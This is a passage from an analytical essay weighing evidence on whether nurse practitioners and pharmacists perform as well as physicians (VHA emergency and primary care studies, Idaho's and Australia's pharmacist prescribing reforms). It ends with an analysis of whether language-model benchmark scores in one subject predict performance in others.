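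Preventable hospitalisations followed the reverse pattern. Nurses raised the rate by 0.56 points among the simplest quarter of patients and by 0.44 points in the next quarter. In the most complex quarter, the estimated fall of 0.51 points could be due to chance. Among the 5 percent of patients with the most dangerous diagnoses, nurses appear to have lowered the rate by 3 points.

Chan and Chen suggest that extra care explains this. Nurses spent much more time on the dangerous cases and were 26 percentage points more likely to admit the patient straight away, which may have prevented some later hospital stays. With simple cases they did little more than a physician would, and may have missed more. If so, a case's apparent simplicity protects the patient less than it seems to, because part of the skill is noticing when a case is not simple. Leng had a similar worry about physician assistants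 seeing patients whom no doctor has assessed.

The claim that the gap shrinks for simpler cases therefore holds for cost and length of stay, but not for the study's main measure of quality. Assigning cases by complexity would save a hospital money, but Chan and Chen's results don't show that it would make patients safer.

### How much does a title reveal?

Besides comparing averages, Chan and Chen estimated how much individual practitioners differ, again using the roster to correct for the patients they received. They measured total spending per case as the cost of the emergency visit plus $19,220 for each hospital admission and each preventable hospitalisation afterwards. They counted practitioners whose cases cost less as more productive.

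Costs varied far more among individual practitioners than between the two professions. A physician one standard deviation costlier than average raised spending per case by 21 percent, and a comparable nurse practitioner raised it by 22 percent, while the average gap between the professions was 6.7 percent. In either profession, a practitioner at the 75th percentile of cost was about $900,000 a year more expensive than one at the 25th, roughly three times the average difference between a nurse practitioner and a physician.

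As a result, the two professions overlap a great deal. On the logarithmic scale that Chan and Chen used, individual effects had a variance of 0.045 among physicians and 0.048 among nurses, and the averages lay 0.067 apart. If both groups followed a bell curve, the difference between a random nurse and a random physician would have a mean of 0.067 and a standard deviation of √(0.045 + 0.048) ≈ 0.305. The nurse would then be the cheaper of the two with probability

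Φ(−0.067 ÷ 0.305) ≈ 0.41,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Chan and Chen estimated the true shapes of the distributions, which are not quite bell curves, and arrived at 38 percent.

A manager who always chose a physician over a nurse practitioner would pick the more productive of the two 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Under the bell-curve approximation, choosing by title would save about 3 percent per case compared with the coin toss. Always choosing the more productive person would save about 12 percent. In a workforce with equal numbers of each profession, title would account for only about 2 percent of the variance in productivity.

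The same figures are evidence against supervision by title. If the law requires physicians to supervise every nurse practitioner but leaves all physicians unsupervised, it covers many people who need little help and misses many physicians who are less productive than the average nurse practitioner. In *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, Smith's 2026 interview for the AMA, Chan called professional title "a coarse signal of productivity".

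There are three reasons to be careful with the 38 percent.

First, it measures spending, not health. When a physician rightly admits a very sick patient, $19,220 is added to the costs attributed to her, while a death adds nothing. The measure does penalise some bad care, since preventable hospitalisations count as costs, but a practitioner could look productive by doing too little. The figure also depends on the average gap. If the true gap for all patients were twice the estimate, nurses would do better in 28 percent of pairs.

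Second, a manager usually can't see who is productive. Chan and Chen needed years of records and a statistical model to find out, and within each profession they found no significant link between productivity and age, sex or place of training. The departments seem not to have known either. They gave harder cases to physicians than to nurses, but within each profession they didn't give harder cases or higher pay to the more productive people. One could tell a practitioner's profession almost perfectly from their pay, but only poorly from their productivity. When managers can't see individual ability, profession may be the best signal they have, even though it is a coarse one.

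Third, everyone in the study already held a licence. The overlap between two trained professions is no evidence that untrained people, or professionals from other fields, would do as well. Because nurse practitioners and physicians both work in health care, the study bears on how titles are ranked within a domain but does not test the domain's outer boundary. Within health care, it supports granting privileges to individuals, as hospitals already do.

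### What did the nursing bodies object to?

Nursing organisations criticised the paper soon after the first version came out, and Brooks (2023) collected their statements in *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*. The AANP and the American Academy of Emergency Nurse Practitioners said the sample was tiny and came from a single setting, and that the work had not been peer-reviewed. The academy added that the paper used inaccurate definitions of full practice authority. The Emergency Nurses Association said it had concerns about the methodology.

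The study has since been peer-reviewed. A sample's precision depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population, so the contrast between the 156 nurses in the study and the 355,000 licensed in the country is a weak basis for the complaint about sample size. With 156 nurses and 1,348 physicians, differences between individuals would add only about 2 percentage points of uncertainty to the average gap in spending if caseloads were equal. Chan and Chen also repeated the analysis in 110 departments with 491 nurse practitioners and found similar results.

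The objection about the setting is stronger. The 44 departments all belong to one health system with mostly male patients, and emergency cases are harder than those in an ordinary clinic. In his interview with Smith, Chan concedes that the results might not apply to primary care, and says he would like to see research on whether training, decision support or supervision narrows the gap.

A further criticism came from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours looser licensing. It noted that the VHA does not require its emergency nurse practitioners to hold an emergency certificate, so most of them trained for family medicine. This may well explain part of the gap, but it doesn't make the VHA unusual. The institute also cites a survey in which 78 percent of nurse practitioners in emergency care held the family certificate. If the criticism is right, "nurse practitioner" is too broad a category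 for emergency work, because one licence covers people whose training differs in ways that matter to patients.

Physicians' representatives have overstated the findings too. In *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, written for the AMA, O'Reilly states that nurse practitioners increased spending in the veterans' system by $129 million. That figure comes from a hypothetical year in which they took a quarter of all the system's emergency cases, when in 2019 they saw 11 percent. Chan and Chen estimated that this would add $197 million in medical spending, with a margin of error that includes zero, and subtracted the savings on wages to get $129 million. If nurse practitioners took only the simplest quarter of cases, the net cost would be $29 million. O'Reilly mentions that the differences within each profession were larger than the difference between them. The AMA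 cites the study in its campaign against wider scope for other professions, to which it has committed $1 million a year.

### Primary care points the other way

In *Doing More with Less* (2022; published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025), Currie and Zhang studied the same health system's primary care clinics, where about a fifth of visits are to nurse practitioners. They followed 802,777 male veterans who were new patients at a clinic. Software assigned each veteran to whichever practitioner had the most room, so here too the choice had little to do with the patient's health. A practitioner counted as effective if few of their patients later needed hospital or emergency care for mental illness, heart and circulatory disease, or conditions that good primary care can manage.

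In the 2022 version, physicians were slightly less effective than nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation, or roughly 3 or 4 percent in a patient's risk of such an episode. Currie and Zhang warn that the difference might reflect which nurses the VHA selects to lead a primary care team.

The two studies may disagree because the nurses did different work or because they had different degrees of independence. Currie and Zhang describe all three professions as having full authority to diagnose and prescribe. Chan and Chen reply that Currie and Zhang's data end in early 2017, only weeks after the reform, so most of these nurses and assistants had worked under some physician oversight. If so, the study shows that nurses do well in primary care with some physician oversight, but not how they would do without it.

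In both studies, the average difference between professions is small compared with the differences between individuals, and which profession does better on average depends on the setting. A legislator who looked only at emergency departments would restrict nurse practitioners, while one who looked only at primary care might restrict physicians.

Currie and Zhang also found that practitioners who were good with one kind of illness tended to be good with others. Patients whose practitioner was one standard deviation better at preventing mental health crises were also less likely to need emergency or hospital care for circulatory disease, by 0.58 percentage points on a base of 7.4 percent. The pattern did not always hold; skill with circulatory disease, for example, did not predict fewer suicides. The finding seems to conflict with Elstein's that one case hardly predicts the next, but this is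 probably because Elstein averaged only a handful of cases for each physician, while Currie and Zhang averaged about a hundred new patients for each practitioner. Performance can vary widely from case to case and still have a stable average, so a long record can measure a practitioner's skill accurately when a short examination does not.

Randomised trials avoid the problem of case selection. A Cochrane review by Miranda Laurant and colleagues, first published in 2005, collected primary care trials in which nurses took over work from doctors. The 2018 update covered 18 trials and concluded that trained nurses probably achieve health outcomes as good as doctors' or better for many patients, who also tend to be slightly more satisfied. But Chan and Chen note that the 2005 edition advised caution, because only one of its studies was large enough to test whether the care was equivalent, and most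 followed patients for a year or less.

Some of the trials also compared fewer than ten nurses with fewer than ten doctors. If practitioners in a trial varied as much as those in the VHA's emergency departments, comparing five nurses with five doctors would give a standard error of about 14 percent from the choice of practitioners alone, twice the gap that Chan and Chen found. Adding patients would not reduce this error, and the trial would need about 160 practitioners from each profession to reliably detect a gap as small as theirs. A small trial that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that nurses and doctors perform equally well, though the trials do make a large difference in ordinary primary care unlikely.

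The nursing bodies usually answer by citing the number of favourable studies. AANP (2024) cited more than 50 in a letter to Bloomberg News. *Practice pathways, education, and regulation influencing nurse practitioners’ decision* (Elvidge, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 79 articles and found emerging evidence that nurse practitioners give safe, effective primary care, but did not assess the quality of each study. More studies strengthen the evidence only if their errors are independent. If healthier patients go to nurses in most places, fifty unadjusted comparisons will all be biased in the nurses' favour.

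### What happens to a whole state?

A change in state law can affect people who never had a choice between a nurse and a physician. In *Nurse Practitioner Independence, Health Care Utilization, and Health Outcomes* (2018), Jeffrey Traczynski and Victoria Udalova compared US states before and after those states let nurse practitioners work independently. After the change, people had more routine check-ups, and patients with conditions that primary care can manage went to emergency departments less. In *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered* (2019), Diane Alexander and Molly Schnell studied nurse practitioners' power to prescribe. Where nurse practitioners gained this power, people reported better mental health and fewer died of causes related to mental illness, including suicide. The improvements were largest in places with few psychiatrists.

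That last detail suggests that the benefit arises because, in a county without a psychiatrist, the alternative to a nurse's prescription is often no prescription. It then hardly matters whether a psychiatrist would have chosen a slightly better drug. Chan and Chen's findings are compatible with this because they measured a different situation, in which a nurse replaces a physician. They also calculated the cost of adding nurses to a department while keeping the same number of physicians. Cutting the average wait by 30 minutes this way costs about $480 per case, mostly for extra tests, treatment and admissions. The cost is lower when the cases are simple.

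Studies that compare states are limited because states differ in many ways besides their nursing laws. *Variation in Patient Outcomes Across Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Levels* (Li, Tahashilder and colleagues, 2025) compared about 1.8 million hospital cases from 2019. In states where nurses had full authority from the start, the odds of readmission within 30 days were 11 percent lower than in the most restrictive states, but the odds of dying in hospital were 11 percent higher. In states where nurses gained full authority only after a transition period, readmissions were 9 percent lower and deaths about the same. Li and colleagues take this as support for a transition period. But the study compared different states in a single year and did not track who treated each patient, so richer or healthier populations could produce the same pattern.

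Fitzpatrick, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States*, tried to do better by choosing states where the law changed abruptly and there was no other major reform of nursing practice in the four years before or the two years after. They found seven, but the national survey they used had usable data for only three: Connecticut, Maryland and Minnesota. They compared changes in these three states with those in states that never granted full authority.

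Their summary is confident. It states that full practice authority "boosts access, utilization, and patient outcomes". The tables offer much less:

- **Visits to nurse practitioners.** In the simplest model, primary care visits with a nurse practitioner rose by 2.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5, which misses the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. After adjustment for local conditions such as income and shortages of clinicians, the rise was 1.0 point with a standard error of 1.8.
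- **The balance between physicians and nurses.** No estimate was significant. Fitzpatrick and colleagues conclude that nurses add to physicians' care without displacing it, but a result this imprecise can't rule displacement out.
- **Emergency departments.** The total number of visits did not differ significantly. Visits for non-urgent reasons ran at a rate ratio of 1.01 in the reforming states and 1.05 elsewhere.
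- **Patients' health.** The measure was whether people could manage daily activities such as washing and dressing. The rate ratio for good functioning was 1.00 in the reforming states and 0.97 elsewhere, and for bad functioning it was 1.02 in both.

In the body of the article, Fitzpatrick and colleagues are more careful. They call the differences in daily functioning negligible and admit that these may reflect who lives in the three states more than the law's effects. One state's fully adjusted estimate is 7.9 points with a standard error of 3.2, which would normally count as significant, but they describe it as insignificant. The Charles Koch Foundation and the Diana Davis Spencer Foundation paid for the research.

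These results do not show that the reforms failed. The fully adjusted estimate for visits is compatible with anything from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 4.5, so a worthwhile improvement in access in three states could easily have gone undetected.

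## What happened when pharmacists gained authority to prescribe?

Pharmacists have mostly gained prescribing authority one drug or condition at a time, often with written instructions about which patients to send to a doctor. The US veterans' health system, by contrast, gave its nurse practitioners full authority in one step. Pharmacists study drugs in much more depth than diagnosis, so legislators who let them prescribe also have to decide how much diagnosing they may do.

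*Effectiveness and safety of pharmacist prescribing* (Teahan, Sharp and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three arrangements. Independent prescribers choose the treatment themselves, as some pharmacists do in Britain and parts of Canada. Collaborative prescribers work under a formal agreement with a doctor or clinical team. Dependent prescribers must follow a protocol or pick from an approved list of drugs.

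### Thirty-nine studies

Teahan and colleagues found 39 studies that compared pharmacists' prescribing with that of doctors (38 studies) or nurses (one study). Of the 39, 26 came from the United States. The studies measured 153 outcomes, such as blood pressure, hospital admissions and prescribing errors.

| Result | Number of outcomes |
|---|---|
| No significant difference | 74 |
| Significantly better with pharmacists | 46 |
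| Significantly better with other prescribers | 4 |
| No statistical test reported | 29 |

If pharmacists and other prescribers were equally good, about 2.5 percent of the tests would still favour each side by chance. With 124 tests, that is about three each. The four results against pharmacists are therefore roughly what chance would produce, but the 46 in their favour need another explanation. (The calculation treats the tests as independent, although many of them concern the same patients.)

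The pharmacists' better results may reflect better prescribing, but their patients may also have been healthier, as the nurses' patients were in the veterans' emergency departments. In the 28 studies that did not assign patients at random, Teahan and colleagues judged the risk of bias critical for 87 outcomes and serious for the other eight, often because researchers had not allowed for differences between the patients. They did not rate any outcome in the 11 randomised trials as low risk. Some of the pharmacists' services also included extra attention, such as telemonitoring, which might have helped patients no matter who prescribed.

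The reviewers therefore rated the certainty of the evidence very low for 142 outcomes and low for the remaining 11. On the scale they used, "very low" means the true effect is probably quite different from the estimate.

Two of the results against pharmacists show why a simple count of results is not very informative. In one study, their patients made more clinic visits, which counted as a worse outcome, but had fewer hospital readmissions. In a trial among older adults with high blood pressure, the pharmacists' patients had more episodes of abnormally low blood pressure, which is a harm and a predictable risk of more vigorous treatment.

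Teahan and colleagues interpret the 74 results without a significant difference as a sign of equivalence, which goes too far. Suppose that 2 percent of doctors' patients and 3 percent of pharmacists' patients suffer some serious harm. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

patients in each group. With 200 in each, it would miss the difference about nine times in ten. To establish equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference they could tolerate, then show that the whole margin of error falls below it.

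The review is still some evidence that pharmacists are not much worse than doctors at the work they did in these studies. But much of that work was adjusting treatment. Many patients had diabetes, high blood pressure or a clotting disorder, which a doctor had usually diagnosed already, and the pharmacist could use a measurement such as blood sugar to check whether the dose was right. Of the 32 studies that measured effectiveness, only six involved independent prescribing. None of the 39 studies included children, and few dealt with mental illness or infections.

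Teahan and colleagues conclude that pharmacist prescribing is a viable policy option, particularly if it proves cheaper. That conclusion is reasonable for the kinds of work in the studies, but the evidence offers much less support for letting pharmacists treat any condition a patient might have.

### A blood-pressure trial in Alberta

Teahan and colleagues excluded some well-known Canadian trials because pharmacists could also prescribe for the comparison groups. One was RxACTION, a randomised trial that Ross Tsuyuki and colleagues published in *Circulation* in 2015. They enrolled 248 people in Alberta whose blood pressure was above target.

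The researchers randomly assigned 181 of these people to a pharmacist who assessed their risk of heart disease, prescribed drugs, ordered laboratory tests and saw them every month for six months. The other 67 received a card for recording their blood pressure, written information, and usual care from their pharmacist and doctor.

Systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, fell by 18.3 points in the first group and 11.8 in the second. After adjustment, the difference was 6.6 points (standard error 1.9), which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 10 points. A reduction of that size should prevent some heart attacks and strokes if it lasts, though the trial was too small and short to measure that effect.

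Nearly two thirds of the 18-point fall also occurred in the comparison group, which received usual care, so the pharmacists can't be credited with all of it. People enter such a trial because a recent reading was high, and high readings tend to be followed by lower ones regardless of treatment.

RxACTION compared ordinary care with intensive care from a pharmacist, which combined prescribing with monthly visits. It did not compare pharmacists with doctors, and a doctor or nurse who saw patients as often might have done equally well. The trial does show that pharmacists with authority to prescribe can run an effective blood-pressure service.

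### Bladder infections in Australia

An Australian evaluation is far larger but has no comparison group. *Pathway to Access UTI Management (PATH-UTI)* (Budden, Martinez-Mardones and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,143 consultations in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory between July 2023 and May 2024. Specially trained pharmacists assessed women aged 18 to 65 who seemed to have a simple bladder infection.

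Pharmacists made the diagnosis largely by following a protocol. A woman who has at least two of the typical symptoms, such as pain on urinating and a frequent need to go, but no vaginal discharge or itching has about a 90 percent chance of having a urinary tract infection. The pharmacist could then supply one of three antibiotics, with trimethoprim as the first choice. The pharmacist had to send her to a doctor or hospital if she had certain warning signs, including a history of repeated infections, or fever, vomiting and pain in the side, which can mean that the infection has reached the kidneys.

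The pharmacists mostly respected these limits. They recorded warning signs in 1,143 consultations and supplied an antibiotic in only 29 of them. Of the 171 women with fewer than two typical symptoms, 20 got an antibiotic. Pharmacists referred 6.9 percent of all patients. The true figure is probably higher, because some pharmacists turned away unsuitable patients before opening a record.

A week later, 14,680 of the patients answered a survey. Of these, 79.4 percent said their symptoms had gone and another 17.9 percent said they had improved. Five percent reported an adverse event, most often a stomach or bowel complaint. The recovery rate for the whole group would be 64 percent if none of the women who didn't reply had recovered, and 83 percent if all of them had.

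It is hard to say how good that is. Budden and colleagues compare it with earlier studies of treatment by doctors, in which 67 to 95 percent of patients recovered, a range so wide that almost any plausible result would fall within it. They also cite studies in which 27 to 42 percent of patients recovered without antibiotics, so not every recovery can be attributed to the pharmacists' treatment.

The women who left the pharmacy without an antibiotic cannot serve as a control group either. Of the 796 who answered the survey, 505 had recovered, but 242 of those had since obtained an antibiotic from someone else. This group also included many women whom pharmacists had referred because of warning signs.

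In Canada, Nathan Beahm and colleagues (2018) compared pharmacists' and doctors' patients with the same complaint. According to Teahan and colleagues, the study found no significant difference in cures after two weeks, and the pharmacists' patients got care sooner. Beahm's team did not assign patients at random.

The Australian survey is also a poor way to detect missed diagnoses. A woman with a sexually transmitted infection that the pharmacist mistook for a bladder infection might feel better after a week and still need treatment. Budden and colleagues report that separate analyses use hospital and doctors' records, which are better for finding such cases.

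Jung, Jung and Sanyal warn in *Community pharmacists and outpatient antimicrobial stewardship* (2026) against extending results like these to harder cases. Pharmacists usually cannot examine the patient fully, order scans or see complete medical records. Most studies of their antibiotic prescribing also involve carefully selected patients and structured protocols. The Australian results are evidence of how pharmacists perform with that protocol and those patients, but they are little evidence of how well a pharmacist would work out the cause of an unexplained fever.

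### Idaho, one drug at a time

Idaho has gone further than most US states in letting pharmacists prescribe. The main account, *Pharmacist Prescriptive Authority* (2020), is by Adams, who directed the state's Board of Pharmacy during the reforms, so it presents the board's view.

Since at least 1998, Idaho's pharmacists had been able to start or change treatment under a written agreement with a doctor. These agreements were less common in neighbourhood pharmacies than in hospitals and clinics, partly because a pharmacist had to find a willing doctor, who might be a competitor. From 2011, legislators removed the need for an agreement in a growing number of cases.

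| Year | What pharmacists could newly prescribe on their own |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Vaccines for people aged 12 or over, and fluoride supplements |
| 2015 | Drugs that reverse opioid overdoses |
| 2016 | Adrenaline injectors for severe allergic reactions, and vaccines from age six |
| 2017 | Drugs to help people stop smoking, and tuberculosis skin tests |
| 2018 | More than 20 further categories of drugs and devices |
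| 2019 | Any drug for a qualifying condition, apart from excluded types such as controlled drugs |

Much of the early pressure to let pharmacists prescribe came from outside the profession. A dentist supported the fluoride provision because some rural communities lacked fluoride, and a group for people with food allergies proposed the adrenaline bill. At a 2017 hearing on drugs that help people quit smoking, legislators remarked that passing a separate bill for each type of medicine was piecemeal.

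They responded with House Bill 191, which let the board add drugs to the list itself if the patient's condition met at least one of four criteria:

- It does not require a new diagnosis.
- It is minor and usually clears up by itself.
- A simple test, which federal rules allow outside a full laboratory, can guide the diagnosis.
- It is an emergency that threatens the patient's health or safety unless someone prescribes at once.

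Each criterion deals with pharmacists' limited training in diagnosis. Either someone else has already made the diagnosis, a mistake is unlikely to do much harm, the diagnosis depends mostly on a test, or waiting for a doctor would be more dangerous than acting. The bill barred the board from adding biological products, drugs that a pharmacy mixes itself, and controlled drugs such as opioids.

The board's rules took effect in July 2018. They mostly listed categories by condition, such as cold sores, because one drug can have several uses and new drugs appear all the time. In 2019 House Bill 182 ended the requirement that the board list each category. The legislature approved the bill unanimously (Broughel, Haunschild and Yatsyshina, 2020, *Reforming the Practice of Pharmacy*). Any condition that met one of the four existing criteria now qualified.

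### What the board asked of pharmacists

The board chose not to require a residency or other advanced qualification. Adams explains that the board saw little connection between training on a hospital ward and the skill needed to recognise a cold sore. Pharmacists could prescribe only where their education had prepared them, and they had to maintain their competence.

Doctors worried less about pharmacists' choice of drug than about whether they would recognise when a patient needed more than a pharmacist could offer. Adams quotes one physician who asked how a pharmacist would know "when a sore throat is a sore throat and when it's really cancer". In response, the board required pharmacists to follow a written protocol stating which patients to treat and which to refer. Adams knew of no other health profession in Idaho with such a requirement.

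The protocols could also restrict prescribing based on the equipment available. Under the board's template for influenza, a pharmacist should refer any patient whose blood oxygen is below 90 percent. A pharmacist who cannot measure blood oxygen should therefore not prescribe for influenza, however well they know the drugs. Pharmacists also had to notify the patient's usual doctor of the care they had given.

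In both Idaho and Australia, officials extended pharmacists' authority mainly by naming conditions, requiring protocols and stating when to refer. Pharmacists there can treat bladder infections, which was once reserved for doctors, but only in patients who meet set criteria. In Britain, by contrast, pharmacists with an extra qualification have been able to prescribe for any condition within their competence since 2006, so the limit depends on the individual pharmacist.

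### A test in place of a list

Idaho has since moved closer to the British approach. The board had already adopted a general test of what pharmacists may do, and the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 527* (2024) put it into statute. Under section 54-1705 of the state's code, which appears in the Idaho Legislature's *Practice of Pharmacy*, pharmacists must decide for themselves whether an act meets three requirements:

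- No state or federal law expressly prohibits it.
- It is consistent with the individual's education, training and experience.
- It is within the standard of care that a reasonable and prudent person with similar training would provide in a similar setting.

This is a standard-of-care rule. The earlier statutes were bright-line rules, which regulate by an explicit list of permitted or forbidden acts. If *L* is the list of permitted acts, a bright-line rule allows an act *a* exactly when

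*a* ∈ *L*.

Idaho's test also depends on the practitioner *p* and the setting *s*. It allows the act exactly when

*a* ∉ *F*, *a* ∈ *T*(*p*) and *a* ∈ *C*(*p*, *s*),

where *F* is the set of forbidden acts, *T*(*p*) is what this practitioner's training covers, and *C*(*p*, *s*) is what a prudent peer would do in that setting. Two pharmacists with the same licence can therefore have different scopes. The result resembles a hospital's privileges, except that pharmacists judge their own competence and the board may disagree later.

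In *Message from the Board Chairman*, Jonas reduces the test to whether the pharmacist can justify the decision as lawful and good care, and whether another prudent pharmacist would make the same decision in a similar situation.

The scope of the new test is not entirely clear. The Idaho Board of Pharmacy's *Pharmaceutical Care Services* (2025) lists diagnosing a patient's condition among the services pharmacists may offer, which goes well beyond the cautious criteria of 2017. The 2024 bill's definition of pharmacy practice also omits those criteria. But *Idaho*, a guide from the training provider Birth Control Pharmacist, still describes prescribing as limited to conditions that are minor or need no new diagnosis.

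The Australian programme illustrates why a standard can adapt to new evidence faster than a list. Its protocol made trimethoprim the first choice, and 95.5 percent of the antibiotics that pharmacists supplied were trimethoprim. But about 27 percent of the relevant bacteria in Australia had become resistant to it, and in March 2025 the national guidelines replaced it with another drug. If a statute had named trimethoprim, pharmacists would have had to wait for legislators to amend the law, whereas under a standard-of-care rule a prudent pharmacist would switch as soon as the evidence justified it.

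Lists work better than a pure standard-of-care rule when the practitioner's judgement is poor. If a woman has a bladder infection and pain in her side, a pharmacist following a protocol that lists this combination as a warning sign has to refer her before anything goes wrong. Under the standard-of-care rule alone, a pharmacist who doesn't recognise the danger may treat her, and the board can only discipline the pharmacist afterwards.

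Louis Kaplow described the general trade-off in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Precise rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply to each case. If a rule costs an extra *W* to write and saves *c* per case, it is cheaper when there are more than *W*/*c* cases. Precise rules therefore suit common, stable situations. When treatments change often, officials have to pay *W* repeatedly, as Idaho's legislators did when they passed a bill for each type of drug.

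Idaho combines fixed prohibitions with requirements that rely on the pharmacist's judgment. The law forbids some acts however competent the pharmacist is. It also makes prescribing conditional on gathering adequate information, recognising the limits of one's own knowledge and referring patients when appropriate, according to the current requirements reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Pharmacist Prescribing* (2026).

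Any new kind of practitioner, human or AI, is hard to compare with a prudent peer, because an act has no accepted standard until enough practitioners have performed it. Idaho avoided much of this problem because its pharmacists had spent years working under agreements, lists and protocols, and the board could also draw on experience in Canada and other states.

### Does anyone know how many patients were harmed?

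In 2022, the California State Board of Pharmacy considered following Idaho, and its *Standard of Care Committee Chair Report* (2022) records the doubts its members heard and raised. A lawyer for the state's medical board told them that the standard of care need not be the best care, and that disputes often come down to opposing experts, with a judge deciding between them. Someone else asked whether patients in Barstow, a small desert town, should expect a lower standard than those in Santa Monica.

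California prohibits corporations from practising medicine but not pharmacy, and committee members also worried that a chain's policies might conflict with its pharmacists' judgement. A related problem is that pharmacies profit from the drugs they sell. Idaho's board dealt with this partly by making it a disciplinary offence to promote unnecessary treatment. Adams points out that many doctors in Idaho also sell the drugs they prescribe.

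The California committee asked whether any data showed that a standard-of-care model improves patient care, and generally agreed that it had too little data to evaluate the issue. Adams had reported in 2020 that nobody had raised a patient safety concern with Idaho's board. The report is mildly reassuring, but it comes from the board that made the reforms, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety.

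Suppose pharmacists write 10,000 prescriptions, one in 1,000 seriously harms the patient, and one harmed patient in 50 complains to the board. The expected number of complaints is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.2. The board would have about an 82 percent chance of receiving no complaints, despite ten serious injuries. These rates are invented, but patients often don't know that a prescription made them ill, and they are even less likely to know which board to write to.

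A better check would be to link pharmacists' prescriptions to later hospital visits and deaths, then compare the pharmacists' patients with similar patients whom doctors treated for the same conditions. Idaho requires pharmacists to document the reasons for their care, so researchers would have records to start from. They would still need to account for the patients whom pharmacists sent to a doctor, who are likely to be the sickest.

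## Is a model that is good in one domain good in others?

Language models that score well in medicine usually also score well in law, history and most other subjects. If this pattern is strong enough, it counts against the assumption that competence clusters by domain. Researchers test for the pattern with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

### Four thousand models and 56 subjects

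*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with subjects that range from nutrition to professional law. Across all pairs of 56 subjects, the correlation between models' scores in the two subjects ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916.

Raw scores treat all questions alike, so Xie and colleagues also fitted an item response model, which statisticians commonly use to score school examinations. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

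*P* = exp(*aθ* + *d*) ÷ (1 + exp(*aθ* + *d*)),

where *θ* is the model's ability in that subject, *d* is how easy the question is, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

This gives each subject its own list of abilities, with one number per model. Xie and colleagues define the general trait as the single list that is closest, on average, to all 56. If *r*_t is the correlation between a candidate list and the abilities in subject *t*, the general trait is the list that minimises

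√(1 − *r*_1²) + √(1 − *r*_2²) + … + √(1 − *r*_56²).

Each term measures one subject's discrepancy from the general trait. It is 0 if the subject's abilities match the trait perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated to it. The median was 0.106.

| Subject | Discrepancy from the general trait | Rank correlation with the general trait |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| Professional accounting | 0.062 | 0.995 |
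| Professional law | 0.080 | 0.993 |
| Professional medicine | 0.135 | 0.988 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.535 | 0.847 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.562 | 0.901 |
| Global facts | 0.572 | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.749 | 0.442 |

The subjects closest to licensed professions all follow the general trait closely, which limits how far they can differ from one another. If two subjects have correlations *r*_1 and *r*_2 with the trait, their correlation with each other is at least

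*r*_1 *r*_2 − √(1 − *r*_1²) √(1 − *r*_2²).

For professional law and professional medicine, this comes to 0.997 × 0.991 − 0.080 × 0.135 ≈ 0.977. By the same reasoning, professional medicine and college medicine, two tests in one domain, have a correlation between 0.983 and 0.996. So *r*_out is about as high as *r*_in, and a law exam would rank these models by medical knowledge almost as well as a second medical exam would.

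The subjects that depart from the trait match the divisions between professions only loosely. Mathematics and physics tend to depart together, so quantitative skill seems to be partly separate from the rest. But within ethics, moral disputes has a discrepancy of 0.016 and moral scenarios has one of 0.562. In moral scenarios, the model reads two short stories and decides which of them describe clear wrongdoing, so the unusual format may matter more than the subject. Chance also plays some part, because college mathematics and global facts have only about 100 questions each, and a model with a true accuracy of 35 percent could easily score anywhere between 26 and 44 percent on a test that short.

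Differences in a model's ability between subjects still affect its ranking. When Xie and colleagues treated each model as equally able in all 56 subjects, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places. Those that fell furthest had done particularly well in subjects such as moral scenarios, professional law and elementary mathematics.

The most extreme figures deserve less weight because the method deliberately pulls each subject's abilities toward the general trait, by an amount chosen to predict answers left out of the fitting. A discrepancy of 0.001 is therefore partly a product of the method. The median correlation of 0.916 isn't affected by this because it comes from raw scores.

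The sample is a bigger concern. About 98 percent of the models are variants that hobbyists and small groups made from a few base models, and half of those with a recorded size have around 7 billion weights. Two variants of one base model share most of their training, so the 4,272 models provide far less evidence than the same number of independent models would. Seventeen of the 20 top-ranked models belong to a single series. Leaderboard users had already questioned the series' results, and its training data may have included the test questions. The leaderboard is now archived, and its models are much weaker than those a clinic would deploy today.

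### Is the general factor only size?

Better-known models show a similar pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. (A loading here is the correlation between a benchmark and the factor.)

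A strong general factor can arise without a single skill behind all the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size, because larger models do better at almost everything. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, reading, arithmetic and running speed would all rise together because older children are better at all three, but this wouldn't show that fast runners of a given age are good readers. Kearns therefore fits a statistical model in which size contributes to several separate capabilities. The dominant factor then disappears, and the new model explains the scores more simply than ordinary factor analysis does.

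If size explains the correlations, they are still useful for choosing between a small model and a large one. But the developers who apply for a licence will mostly submit large, recent models. Suppose that a model's ability in any domain is the sum of a general part, with a variance of 11 across all models, and a part specific to that domain, with a variance of 1. The correlation between two domains is then

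11 ÷ (11 + 1) ≈ 0.92,

which is about what Xie and colleagues found. If the applicants are all strong, the variance of the general part might be only 1. With the specific parts unchanged, the correlation falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. A law score would then account for only a quarter of the variance in medical scores.

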